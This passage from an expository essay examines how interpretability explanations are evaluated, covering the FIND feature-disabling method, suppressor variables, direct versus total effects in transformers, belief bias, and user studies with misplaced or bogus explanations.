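Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues repeated the study with a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word in both directions. On Yelp, disabling rank A left macro F1 almost unchanged, at 0.798 instead of 0.799, while disabling rank B lowered it to 0.785. They suggested that the word clouds might not explain these features accurately. This may be right, but nothing in the agreement scores indicates it. If the researchers had been debugging that network, the same procedure would have counted its mismatches as faults in the model. Their results also allow another explanation. Disabling any twenty of the three ranks' thirty features lowered this network's score on Yelp by less than four points, so the features duplicated one another heavily,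 and even a perfect ranking might have looked weak.

The ambiguity is easy to state exactly for two classes. Assume that each feature's phrases really do go with one class in new reviews. Let readers name that class for a share $r$ of the features, let the weights favour it for a share $m$, and let the two kinds of error be independent. The expected rate of agreement is then

$$A = rm + (1-r)(1-m)$$

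If readers are right 90% of the time and a network is right 80% of the time, the readers agree with the network on 74% of features. Agreement is also 74% if the readers are right 80% of the time and the network 90%, so the score doesn't show which was more accurate.

The second term in the formula covers features that readers and the network both get wrong, which also count as agreement. The formula treats these errors as independent, so such features will be more common than it implies if readers and the network tend to make the same errors. For example, people who share a prejudice with those who labelled the training data may well approve the features that the network learned from that data.

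### Agreement that the procedure creates

Immediately after FIND disables the mismatched features, all the remaining features agree with the majority answers. A developer might be tempted to report this agreement as a sign that the network now works in a way people endorse.

The same thing would happen if the answers were random. If a coin toss labelled each of thirty features "positive" or "negative", about fifteen labels would match the weights. Disabling the other fifteen features would leave a network whose weights all match the labels.

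The guarantee lasts until the developer fine-tunes the last layer. The remaining weights then adjust to the loss of the others, and a feature that slightly favoured "surgeon" may end up slightly favouring "nurse". Comparing the old answers with the new weights could therefore show some disagreement, but most of the agreement would still come from the selection, so a rise in agreement after debugging would not be evidence. Changes in accuracy and bias on held-out examples are evidence because the selection doesn't guarantee them.

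### What a pair of weights amounts to

The agreement score depends on which class a feature's weights favour, and this is slightly less obvious than it sounds. With two classes, the classifier's probabilities depend only on the gap between the class scores:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{pos}}}{p_{\text{neg}}} = \sum_i \left(W_{\text{pos},i} - W_{\text{neg},i}\right) f_i + \left(b_{\text{pos}} - b_{\text{neg}}\right)$$

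The left-hand side is the log-odds of a positive review, which is zero when the classes are equally likely. Adding 5 to both of a feature's weights changes both class scores by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. A single weight therefore can't be interpreted on its own. A feature's contribution to a prediction is the difference between its two weights multiplied by its value, or activation.

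For the rank C feature above, the difference is 0.209 − 0.385 = −0.176 for each unit of activation. Anyone who looked only at the weight for the positive class, 0.209, would wrongly conclude that the feature supports "positive". The rank B feature with "delicious" in its cloud had weights of 0.137 and −0.135, a difference of 0.272.

Going by these differences, the rank B feature looks more influential. But suppose, with invented activations, that a review raises the rank C feature to 3 and the rank B feature to only 0.5. Their contributions are then

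$$-0.176 \times 3 = -0.528 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.272 \times 0.5 = 0.136$$

The rank C feature multiplies the odds of "positive" by about 0.59, and the rank B feature multiplies them by about 1.15. In this review, the feature with the smaller difference has almost four times the effect.

Neither version of the agreement score takes this into account. The Yelp score uses only the sign of the difference, so a worker can earn the same 2 points for a feature with a difference of 0.001 as for one with a difference of 1. The Amazon score rescales the weights, which removes their overall size. Weights of 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0 become 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and so do weights a hundred times larger. A worker who correctly sees that a cloud has nothing to do with any category earns 0, the same as one who picks the category with the lowest weight.

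A feature with a large contribution may contribute the same amount to every review, in which case it doesn't help distinguish good reviews from bad ones. For a linear model, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives a feature's contribution relative to the average as its weight times the difference between its value and its mean. SHAP, a popular method of dividing a prediction among a model's inputs, takes this form in the linear case. If the rank C feature averages 2.8 across reviews, its activation of 3 shifts the log-odds by only −0.035 compared with a typical review. If the rank B feature averages 0.1, its activation of 0.5 shifts them by 0.109, so the rank B feature matters more again. The earlier calculation corresponds to removing a feature by setting it to zero, and this one to setting it to its average. A developer needs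 to decide which comparison is relevant before calling either feature important.

### Features that help without predicting anything

A feature's weights and activation describe what the classifier does with it. A strong weight towards "positive" does not necessarily mean that the feature is itself a sign of a positive review. Neuroscientists often trained classifiers on brain recordings and inferred that the channels with large weights were the places where brain activity reflected the task. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed that this inference can be completely wrong.

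A version of their simplest example needs two features. Let the class $y$ be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let $n$ be random noise from a standard normal distribution, unrelated to $y$. The features are

$$x_1 = y + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

The rule $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $y$ exactly, so a classifier with weights of 1 and −1 is always right. The weights are equally large, even though $x_2$ is pure noise and a guess at the class from $x_2$ alone would be right half the time.

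Without $x_2$, the best rule is to guess the sign of $x_1$. When $y$ is 1, this guess is right if the noise is above −1, which has probability $\Phi(1) \approx 0.841$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. By symmetry, the probability is the same when $y$ is −1. Removing $x_2$ therefore lowers accuracy from 100% to about 84%, and retraining cannot recover the loss because the information needed to cancel the noise is gone.

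Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor variable. It improves predictions by cancelling irrelevant variation in another feature, although it has no relationship with the class.

Something similar could happen in FIND's network. Because only the strongest phrase sets a feature's value, a long review has more chances to produce a high value. A feature for praise will therefore tend to rise with length, even in reviews that are no more favourable. Another feature might respond to filler such as "and then we", which also becomes more likely as a review gets longer. Even if length has nothing to do with sentiment, the network can correct the praise feature by giving the filler feature a weight towards "negative". Workers who saw the filler cloud would correctly answer "neither" about its phrases, although the feature would be useful for this correction. FIND would count the mismatch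 as a flaw and disable the feature.

The formula for $A$ assumes that every feature's phrases go with one class or the other. A suppressor breaks this assumption, and the reader's judgement can then differ from the weights without either being wrong.

A suppressor can have a larger weight than an informative feature. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the average signal differs between two classes in one channel and is identical in the other. The two channels' noise is correlated, and the best linear classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. The informative channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, the uninformative one 0.04, and the classifier's combination of them 0.92. Both weights are positive, so their signs don't reveal which channel is the suppressor. Weights directly indicate how channels relate to the class only if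 the channels are uncorrelated, which Haufe and colleagues say is hardly ever true of real neuroimaging data. Text features that respond to overlapping phrases are unlikely to be uncorrelated either.

For linear models they propose a conversion. Instead of the weights $\mathbf{w}$, look at the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which one obtains by multiplying the weights by the features' covariance matrix. In the two-feature example this gives

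$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The value for $x_2$ is now zero, which is correct if the aim is to find features that carry information about the class. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) finds that this conversion gives a suppressor no importance, but that two common tests that disturb a feature and measure how much worse the model performs do give it some importance.

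The weights and the covariance can both be correct, because they describe different things. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes features that influence a model's output from features that are statistically related to the target it predicts. Here $x_1$ does both, while $x_2$ only influences the output. The paper's example is a disease that is equally common in men and women, with a blood marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, so a clinician who sees that sex affects the diagnosis may wrongly infer that it is a risk factor. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) reaches a similar view of SHAP values, which analysts can calculate to follow either the model or the data, depending on what they need.

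A developer deciding which features to remove needs to know how each one influences the output. The zero for $x_2$ would suggest that the feature is disposable, but removing it lowers accuracy by 16 points. If the developer instead wants to know whether "and then we" is a sign of a bad review, the zero is the better answer.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that many popular methods, including LIME, assign importance to suppressors, so experts cannot straightforwardly validate a model by checking whether the highlighted features make sense to them. They also point out that a model's weight on a protected attribute such as sex may serve to remove that attribute's influence from the output. Similarly, in the gender experiments, a feature that responds to "she" might be cancelling gender information carried by other features, and disabling it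 would then increase bias. This is another possible but untested reason why the abusive-language classifier became more biased after the workers' choices.

Even the word "use" is ambiguous for suppressors. If the noise in the two-feature example rises by 1, both features rise by 1 and the output stays the same, so the model appears insensitive to the noise. If someone fixes $x_2$ at zero and leaves $x_1$ alone, the noise passes into the output. This intervention creates a combination of values that never occurs in the data, and for that combination the weight on $x_2$ matters a great deal.

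### Components that act through other components

FIND's thirty features feed directly into the class scores, so setting one of them to zero in a fixed network changes the log-odds by exactly that feature's contribution.

Components deeper in a model, including most attention heads, have no column of their own in the final table of weights. Attention heads move information between words, and Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest disabling them, rather than single features, in BERT. In modern language models, researchers have a partial substitute for the missing column. Each component adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which later components use and add to. A final table of weights converts the total into a score for every possible next word. Researchers can estimate which words' scores a component raises by multiplying its output by that table, a technique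 called direct logit attribution.

The estimate covers only a component's direct effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) defines this as the change in the output when the component changes and all the others keep their values, and defines the total effect as the change when later components can also respond. Removing a component measures its total effect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that reading a component through the output weights cannot measure the part of its effect that passes through later components.

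The indirect part can be large. For example, one component might add $a$ to the score for some word, and a later component might read $a$ and add $-0.8a$. Based on the output weights, the earlier component has an effect of 1 per unit, but its total effect is 0.2. If the later component added $-1.3a$ instead, the total effect would be −0.3, and the output weights would indicate the wrong direction.

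Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found this kind of cancellation in a four-layer language model. Six of the eight attention heads in the third layer consistently wrote the opposite of what one head in the first layer had written, and together erased about 91% of its output. On a sample of training texts, these six heads removed an average of 61% of that head's apparent contribution to the choice between the two most likely next words.

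The researchers also gave the model a sentence about something in a cupboard that ended "either on the top or on the", and the model completed it with "bottom". Direct logit attribution indicated that the first-layer head favoured "bottom" over "top". The result was the same when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so the head could not have been responding to the cupboard. They studied only one head in one small model and picked it because the erasure was so striking. The 61% figure therefore doesn't show what is typical.

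*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) compares direct and total effects more broadly in Chinchilla, a much larger language model, as it answered multiple-choice questions. Across the 45 components with the largest direct effects, total effects followed direct effects "only somewhat". The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and one attention head affected the answer mostly through later heads.

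Output weights can be quite accurate for the direct route. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared readings from the weights with direct effects measured by intervention, and the two were largely similar. This supports the arithmetic but is not evidence about the indirect routes.

Large direct weights can also be unimportant. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines a single-layer model that has to represent the connections between thousands of word fragments in only 256 dimensions. For the fragment "IN", the largest direct weight pointed to "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Other routes through the model usually outweighed this connection. Its effect on the model's predictions was about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective connections from "IN", and it made the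 predictions worse. But a feature for Chinese text in the same model had large weights that were helpful and easy to understand, and the paper concludes that weights are not inherently misleading. A person who rejected the link from "IN" to "utions" would be right despite its large weight, though removing the link would barely change the model's predictions.

### When the weights are enough

Weights are an adequate standard for the narrow claim that a feature pushes a particular classifier towards a particular class, provided the feature feeds directly into the class scores, as FIND's do. The check has to use the difference between the feature's weights for the classes and, if the size of the push matters, multiply it by the feature's activations on real texts. Correlations between features don't undermine this claim, because it is about the classifier's calculation, but they matter if someone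 wants to conclude that the phrases are themselves evidence for the class. After retraining, the check has to be repeated with the new weights.

Agreement with the weights is also a valid standard only if people were asked about something the weights determine. FIND's workers judged whether phrases convey praise or complaint in restaurant reviews, and those judgements should be checked against labelled reviews. To test what people know about the network, a study has to ask which class the network counts the feature towards and give people some evidence about that. Wong and colleagues provided this evidence by showing workers each feature's weight beside its picture.

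Even then, a person can score highly by using common sense. Hase and Bansal's balancing of test items suggests a remedy, which is to include equal numbers of features whose weights follow common sense and features whose weights go against it. A person who relied only on the phrases would then score 50%, and anyone who did reliably better would have to be using what they had learned about the network.

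## Do people approve explanations because they match their beliefs?

People tend to judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. Psychologists call this belief bias, and they have mostly studied it with syllogisms, short arguments in which a conclusion is supposed to follow from two premises. Participants have to say whether the conclusion follows, ignoring whether it is true.

### Cigarettes and addictive things

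Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, illustrate the bias with arguments from a 1983 experiment by Evans and colleagues. Here are two of them:

- No cigarettes are inexpensive. Some addictive things are inexpensive. Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.
- No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. Therefore, some cigarettes are not addictive.

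Both arguments are valid and have the same form, but participants accepted the first 92% of the time and the second only 46%. Swapping the conclusions makes both arguments invalid. For instance, the first pair of premises doesn't establish that some cigarettes are not addictive, because every cigarette could be both expensive and addictive. The table gives the acceptance rates for all four combinations.

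| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid argument** | 92% | 46% |
| **Invalid argument** | 92% | 8% |

Whether the argument was logically valid changed the acceptance rate by 38 points when the conclusion was unbelievable, but made no difference when it was believable. One theory, selective scrutiny, explains this by supposing that people accept believable conclusions uncritically and reason carefully only about the others. A person who debugged a model this way would accept familiar-looking components without checking them and examine only the odd ones.

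Trippas and colleagues are more cautious, because acceptance rates can differ like this even when people reason equally well in both cases. Suppose that each argument gives a reader an impression of its strength. Impressions vary from one argument to the next with a standard deviation of 1, and they average 0 for invalid arguments and 1 for valid ones. The reader accepts an argument if the impression exceeds some threshold $c$, so

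$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{valid}) = \Phi(1 - c), \qquad P(\text{accept} \mid \text{invalid}) = \Phi(-c)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With a lenient threshold of −1 for believable conclusions, the reader accepts 98% of the valid arguments and 84% of the invalid ones. With a threshold of 0.5 for unbelievable conclusions, the figures are 69% and 31%. The gap is 14 points in one case and 38 in the other, although valid and invalid arguments are equally easy to tell apart in both.

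Trippas and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to 22 studies with 993 participants. Across the studies, the believability of a conclusion did not generally change people's ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones, although individuals differed in ways that seemed related to their reasoning ability. On this account, believability mainly changes how readily people call an argument valid.

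People who approve plausible explanations too often might still approve correct ones more often than incorrect ones, if explanations always contained evidence about how the model works. The bias would then be a fairly minor problem for debugging. But a FIND word cloud gives the same impression whatever the network's weights are, so whether people approve it depends only on how readily they approve explanations.

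Having no stake in the model doesn't do much to protect crowd workers from belief bias. Trippas and colleagues distinguish belief bias from motivated reasoning because belief bias appears even with beliefs that don't matter to the person, such as whether roses are flowers.

### What makes an explanation acceptable

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research from philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to one another. According to one theory he reviewed, Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence, people are more likely to accept an explanation that is consistent with their prior beliefs. Other things being equal, they also prefer explanations that cite fewer causes and account for more events.

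In an experiment by Read and Marcus-Newhall, participants read about Cheryl, who had gained weight, felt tired and was nauseous. They preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to the explanation that she had stopped exercising and also had mononucleosis and a stomach virus. This preference may be sensible, since three separate causes are usually less likely to occur together than one pregnancy. Lombrozo therefore ran similar experiments in which the simpler explanation was less likely. In an invented example, one person in 1,000 has a disease that explains every symptom, while two independent diseases that explain them jointly each affect one in 20. One person in 400 then has both diseases, so the pair is 2.5 times as likely as the single disease. Miller reports that participants who did not know how common the diseases were chose the simpler explanation. Those who did know preferred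 it less strongly, but they still chose the combination only when it was considerably more likely.

An accurate description of a mixed feature in FIND has two parts, such as "surgery, and also men". A reader who prefers simple, single-cause explanations may settle on "surgery" and miss the second part.

Using an explanation can also make it seem more credible. Miller describes a study by Preston and Epley in which participants learned about a psychological claim that was new to most of them. Those who listed observations that the claim could explain rated it more probable than those who did not. Somebody who reads a label for a component and then finds examples that fit it might likewise become more confident in the label without learning anything about the component's effect.

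Relying on prior beliefs often gives the right answer, but a developer needs to find the cases where it doesn't. If 27 of a network's 30 features behave as people expect, a person who assumes that all of them do will be right about 90% of the features and find none of the three faults.

Miller suggests that if the aim is to build trust, designers should consider simplicity, generality and coherence with prior beliefs alongside likelihood, or even above it. Someone looking for faults needs almost the opposite, because an explanation chosen to fit the reader's beliefs is less likely to reveal anything unexpected. Plausibility also affects opinions of the whole system. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites an image-classification study in which implausible explanations led people to underestimate the classifier's accuracy.

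### Predicting a model that defies common sense

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, brought these ideas into research on language models. They had particular reason to worry about crowd workers, who earn more per hour if they hurry, because time pressure makes people rely more on prior beliefs. Neutral material, such as passages from Wikipedia, also seems to encourage belief bias, whereas threatening or offensive material makes people think harder.

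Their first experiment tested forward simulation. The models answered questions by picking out a span of words from a short Wikipedia passage. The good model, a version of BERT trained to do this properly, answered about 75% of the questions correctly. The researchers trained the poor model to follow an absurd rule, which was to choose the first place in the passage where the last word of the question appears. Asked when the Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded, a model following this rule answers "recorded", when the right answer is the 9th century. The poor model answered about 15% of the questions correctly.

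Participants saw a question and a passage and had to select the answer that the model would give. They were told explicitly that the task was not to give the right answer. After each question, their answers locked and they saw the model's answer, so everyone had a chance to learn how the model tended to respond. Some groups saw no explanation. The others saw highlights on the ten words that had mattered most to the model's choice, according to one of two methods.

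The simpler method, known as gradients, measures how fast the output changes when the numbers that represent a word change slightly. It can miss important inputs. Take the function $F(x) = \min(x, 1)$ and an input of 2. Raising the input from 0 to 2 has lifted the output from 0 to 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so the gradient gives the input no credit. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the slope along a path from a neutral reference input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

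$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output.

González and colleagues repeated the experiment with distractors, extra sentences that often fool models but not people. In total, 123 people took part, and each gave 35 answers. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of participants' answers that matched the model's answer, followed by the percentage that matched the true answer.

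| | No explanation | Integrated gradients | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor model | 16 / 48 | 58 / 22 | 69 / 6 |
| Poor model, distractors | 12 / 34 | 63 / 18 | 72 / 15 |
| Good model | 45 / 46 | 84 / 88 | 79 / 81 |
| Good model, distractors | 38 / 48 | 52 / 35 | 49 / 60 |

Without explanations, people matched the poor model's answer 16% of the time and the true answer 48% of the time. They had repeatedly seen the model give silly answers, but most did not work out its rule. González and colleagues take the 48% as a sign of belief bias. This is a rough measure, because at least 36% of the answers matched neither the model nor the truth. The researchers acknowledge that some participants may have been guessing or not trying very hard.

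Explanations changed this a great deal. With gradients, people matched the poor model 69% of the time and gave the true answer only 6% of the time. When an explanation gave people usable evidence of strange behaviour, most of their predictions followed that evidence rather than their beliefs.

It is less clear how far this counts as understanding. The highlighted words could include the model's answer, in which case a participant only had to copy it. Something like this probably happened with the good model, where integrated gradients raised the share of *true* answers from 46% to 88%. The highlights seem to have helped people find the right answer in the passage, whether or not they learned anything about the model. Hase and Bansal had avoided this problem by hiding the explanations during the test. González and colleagues object that this makes the task too hard to learn from the number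 of examples a participant can reasonably see, and that people who cannot learn the task will fall back on their beliefs. Both concerns seem right, so showing the explanations during the test and hiding them each have a drawback.

The good model with distractors is the closest of the four cases to ordinary debugging, because the model usually behaves sensibly but sometimes makes a mistake no person would make. Explanations helped least in this case. With gradients, participants' answers matched the model's 49% of the time, not significantly more than the 38% without explanations, and they gave the true answer 60% of the time. People may find it easier to recognise that a model is absurd than to predict when a sensible one will make a mistake.

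### Which explanation method is better?

Which method scored higher depended on the model. On the good model, integrated gradients scored 84% and the other method 79%. On the poor model, integrated gradients scored 58% and the other method 69%. A researcher who had tested only the good model would have recommended integrated gradients.

The reversal appears only when each participant's early answers are left out. González and colleagues discarded the first 15 as training because accuracy rose at around that point in the groups with explanations. That choice is defensible, but with all 35 answers included, gradients lead integrated gradients on both models, by 82% to 71% on the good one and by 64% to 34% on the poor one. The gap between the methods was larger on the poor model in both analyses, so the choice of model affected the comparison whether or not the ranking reversed.

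Hase and Bansal balanced their test items because people can match a good model simply by giving true answers. The size of the problem depends on how good the model is. Imagine a participant who learns the model's answer from the explanation for a share $k$ of the questions and gives the true answer to all the rest. If the model is right with probability $a$, the participant matches it with probability

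$$M = k + (1-k)a$$

When $a$ is 0.75, a participant who learns nothing from the explanations scores 75%, and one who learns the model's answer to 40% of the questions scores 85%. When $a$ is 0.15, the same two participants score 15% and 49%. The difference between them is 10 points with the good model and 34 with the poor one. As $a$ approaches 1, the difference disappears. A study that only uses models that behave as people expect therefore cannot separate understanding from belief, however many participants it has. (Real participants scored lower than the formula implies on the good model, because without help they often failed to find the true answer.)

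### Choosing between two models

In the second experiment, 48 participants saw highlights from two models side by side and chose the one they thought would perform better. When choosing between the good model and the absurd one, they were correct 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with gradients, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The researchers then replaced the absurd model with a smaller version of BERT that did the task properly but less well. It scored about 20 points below the good model on F1, which measures the overlap between a model's answers and the correct ones. With gradients, participants still chose correctly 85% of the time. With integrated gradients, their accuracy fell to 52%, about chance.

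González and colleagues suggest that when both models roughly match human expectations, people can no longer rely on their beliefs and have to think analytically. This fits the result for integrated gradients, but the 85% for gradients shows that the second comparison was not inherently hard. The comments participants wrote after each choice, describing how the worse model would fail, give a better idea of what went wrong. In the comparison with the absurd model, 70–80% of the comments were generic, for example that one model was right and the other wrong. In the second comparison, about half of the comments on integrated gradients complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant, compared with about 15% for gradients.

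Highlights could seem "irrelevant" because they described the model badly, or because they accurately described a model that uses punctuation and stray words. Participants had no way to tell which, so they judged the highlights by whether a sensible reader would use those words. González and colleagues leave open the possibility that integrated gradients is the more faithful method, in which case the crowd workers rated its highlights lower for accurately showing what the model used. They add that experts, such as an engineer debugging the system, might not find these highlights irrelevant and could make better use of them.

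The experiment did not include experts, but expertise may not remove the problem. Bauer et al. (2023) studied laypeople who played an investment game and property professionals who estimated prices for German apartments. Explanations of an AI system's predictions changed how people weighed information and how they thought the world worked. But these changes were subject to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs, so misconceptions could persist and even accumulate.

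### Explanations with no connection to the model

If people approve explanations because they match their beliefs, they should approve even explanations that contain no information about the model. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) tested this in *My, my, how can I resist you?* with "bogus explanations", which sound plausible but are unrelated to how the system made its predictions.

Each of 80 participants heard short clips of ten old Eurovision songs, read the lyrics, and guessed whether each song had come first or last in the contest. They then saw predictions, supposedly from an AI system, and could change their answers. The software actually generated the predictions so that exactly half were right and about half contradicted the participant. Half of the participants also saw an explanation for each prediction. The researchers produced each explanation by picking a line of the lyrics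 at random, telling ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and asking it to explain why.

Participants switched to the system's answer in only 8% of the cases where it disagreed with their own intuition, both with and without explanations. Ten people in the group without explanations switched at least once, compared with seven in the group with them. Average trust ratings were slightly higher with explanations (−0.22 compared with −0.55, on a scale from −2 to 2), but only 31 people filled in that questionnaire. None of the differences in switching or in opinions of the system was statistically significant.

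The explanations did not persuade people to change their answers, but many people found them plausible. Of the 23 who commented on this, ten called the explanations plausible to some degree, and another five said they were plausible but the system had too little information to predict well. Participants had learned that the system knew only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics, but nobody pointed out that some explanations mentioned the singer's emotional delivery or the tempo.

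The experiment has serious limits as a test of belief bias. Participants had committed to an answer before they saw the system's, which may have made them reluctant to change their own. No group received genuine explanations, so the results can't show whether people would have treated those differently. Most participants already knew at least one of the songs.

*Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) found that participants considered explanations useful even when the parts conflicted and did not help them detect misinformation. The researchers suspected that participants were picking out whatever supported their existing opinion, but found no strong evidence of this beyond participants' general tendency to keep their first decision with every kind of explanation.

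Inattention may explain some of these results. In a later experiment, reported in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found that many participants spent surprisingly little time on the explanations. Someone who barely reads an explanation will keep their original answer, whether or not they tend to favour explanations that agree with them.

In the Eurovision experiment, people found a baseless explanation plausible, but this did no harm because they didn't act on it. In human debugging, however, the developer acts on their judgement of the explanation.

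### Opinions formed during a debugging session

People also form beliefs about the model while they work. After five good explanations in a row they may stop checking carefully, and after five bad ones they may start rejecting everything. In a 2021 study by Nourani and colleagues, people who first saw a system behave correctly later tended to rely on it too much, while those who first saw errors underestimated it. A 2020 study by Honeycutt and colleagues found no such order effects, although letting people correct the system lowered their trust in it.

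Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues re-examined the question with 713 participants in two experiments (*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, AAAI 2026). They showed people blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly marked the region that had led an image classifier to detect a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. The classifier was fictitious, so the researchers could decide when it made mistakes.

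In the first experiment, 359 people each judged 40 images. The box was correct for 60% of the images, but the timing of the errors differed between three groups. For one group, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for the third it stayed constant. Participants' boxes overlapped the true position by 75–76% on average in all three groups. The groups' ratings of the classifier's accuracy and trustworthiness were also nearly identical.

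The order of the errors had only one clear effect, which was on difficult images with a misplaced box. Participants' final boxes overlapped the classifier's by 19% if most of the errors had come early, and by 24% in the other two groups. Correcting every misplaced box perfectly would still have left an overlap of about 13%, because half of them covered a quarter of the face. Early errors therefore seem to have made people a little less willing to follow the classifier when they could not see the face clearly.

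In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed that the researchers had updated the classifier in between. The classifier was 40%, 60% or 80% accurate in the first session, depending on the group, and 60% accurate for everyone in the second. In the second session, the groups agreed with the classifier to almost the same extent, and the accuracy of their corrections differed only slightly. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed.

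These experiments are larger and better controlled than most in this area, and they make it unlikely that the order of errors seriously distorts feedback on tasks like this one. But people had little need to rely on their beliefs, because anyone can check whether a box surrounds a face by looking at the picture. When the researchers made the picture harder to see, the small order effect appeared. A person who reads a description of a hidden feature usually has no similar way to check it. The experiments also cover only one kind of explanation and one source of bias, and Pesenti and colleagues note that other biases might be more harmful.

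### Removing the help that beliefs give

Besides using models of different quality, González and colleagues recommend removing ambiguity from the instructions, because people tend to interpret an unclear question to fit what they already believe. The FIND question about restaurant reviews may have been unclear in this way, since it did not mention the model. They also recommend reducing time pressure, for instance by paying for accuracy as well as for the number of completed tasks.

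Researchers can also record what each participant already knows, so that they don't average together people who know the answer and people who don't. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants said for each problem whether they knew the answer, might be able to work it out, or could not solve it. People who knew the answer could check the AI system's solution without an explanation. People who could not solve the problem did better with any of the explanations than with the solution alone.

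A more radical remedy is to use a fictitious domain, in which nobody has relevant beliefs. In a 2019 experiment by Slack and colleagues, the models recommended recipes and medicines to aliens. Participants had no idea what an alien likes to eat, so they could not predict the recommendation from common sense, and a correct prediction had to come from the explanation or from luck. Wong and colleagues did something similar with real photographs by hiding the name of the class.

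For a text classifier, an experimenter could teach participants an invented language in which "florp" is a compliment for half of them and an insult for the other half, then show everyone the same feature with its weights. Participants who understood the display would say the feature counts towards whichever class the weights favoured. Those who ignored the weights could only guess or rely on the meaning they had been taught.

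Fictitious domains also remove the knowledge that makes people useful for debugging. Nobody can say whether a model should use an alien's age to choose its medicine, so such an experiment can test whether people understand an explanation, but not whether they would make good decisions about which components to keep. Participants may also read the weights more carefully when the word is "florp", which means nothing to them, than when it is "love", so they may seem more attentive than they are in practice.

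## Do people notice a wrong explanation or a hidden fault?

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 200 participants on a set of meaningless curves, so they had no prior beliefs to fall back on. The study made explanations worse by a known amount and measured the effect on participants.

Each curve was a random walk, a line of 200 points that drifts up and down by chance. Somewhere along it the researchers added a peak or a valley 30 points wide. A simulated AI system labelled curves with an added peak "Class A" and those with an added valley "Class B". The random drift produced bumps of about the same size, so participants could not easily tell by eye which bump counted. A heat map over the curve marked the stretch that had decided the label but did not show whether it was a peak or a valley, so participants still had to look at the curve and work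 out the rule.

### Moving the heat map

One group saw the heat map in the right place. For the other three, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the added bump. Everyone predicted the labels of 20 curves with feedback and then 20 more without it. The table shows their accuracy on the last 20, where guessing would score 50%, and how many could describe the rule afterwards.

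| Correctness of the heat map | Labels predicted correctly | Participants who described the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Participants clearly did worse with heat maps that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones. The result for 85% is uncertain, because the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 2. Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make no difference. But participants at 70% already scored close to chance, so they could not do much worse.

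Few participants scored near the 69% average. With fully correct heat maps, 23 of the 51 participants correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels, while many of the others did about as well as chance. Only twelve of those 23 described the rule; nine described a different one, and two reported no pattern.

The researchers asked participants how well they understood the system, but not whether the heat maps were wrong. With correct heat maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the system worked. At 70% correctness 40% still agreed, and at 55% correctness 37% did, although hardly anyone in those two groups could describe the rule and nobody in them scored above 75%.

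People's ratings of the explanations were related to their scores only when the heat maps were fully correct. In that group, the correlations for five rated statements ranged from 0.28 to 0.43, while in the other groups they were mostly near zero. Even with correct heat maps, the relationship held mainly among participants who learned to predict at least 80% of the labels. For the rest, the correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.10. This comparison is weak evidence because it splits 51 people by the same score that the ratings are supposed to track. If it holds up, though, it is a problem for anyone who uses ratings to judge whether an explanation is good, because the ratings are informative only if the explanation is already correct.

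Participants with misplaced heat maps never saw a correct one, and their average accuracy stayed around chance throughout the training. People who had first learned the rule from correct heat maps might well notice if a later one marked the wrong bump. The experiment also had no group without heat maps, so the misplaced ones may have drawn attention away from the right bump or may just not have helped.

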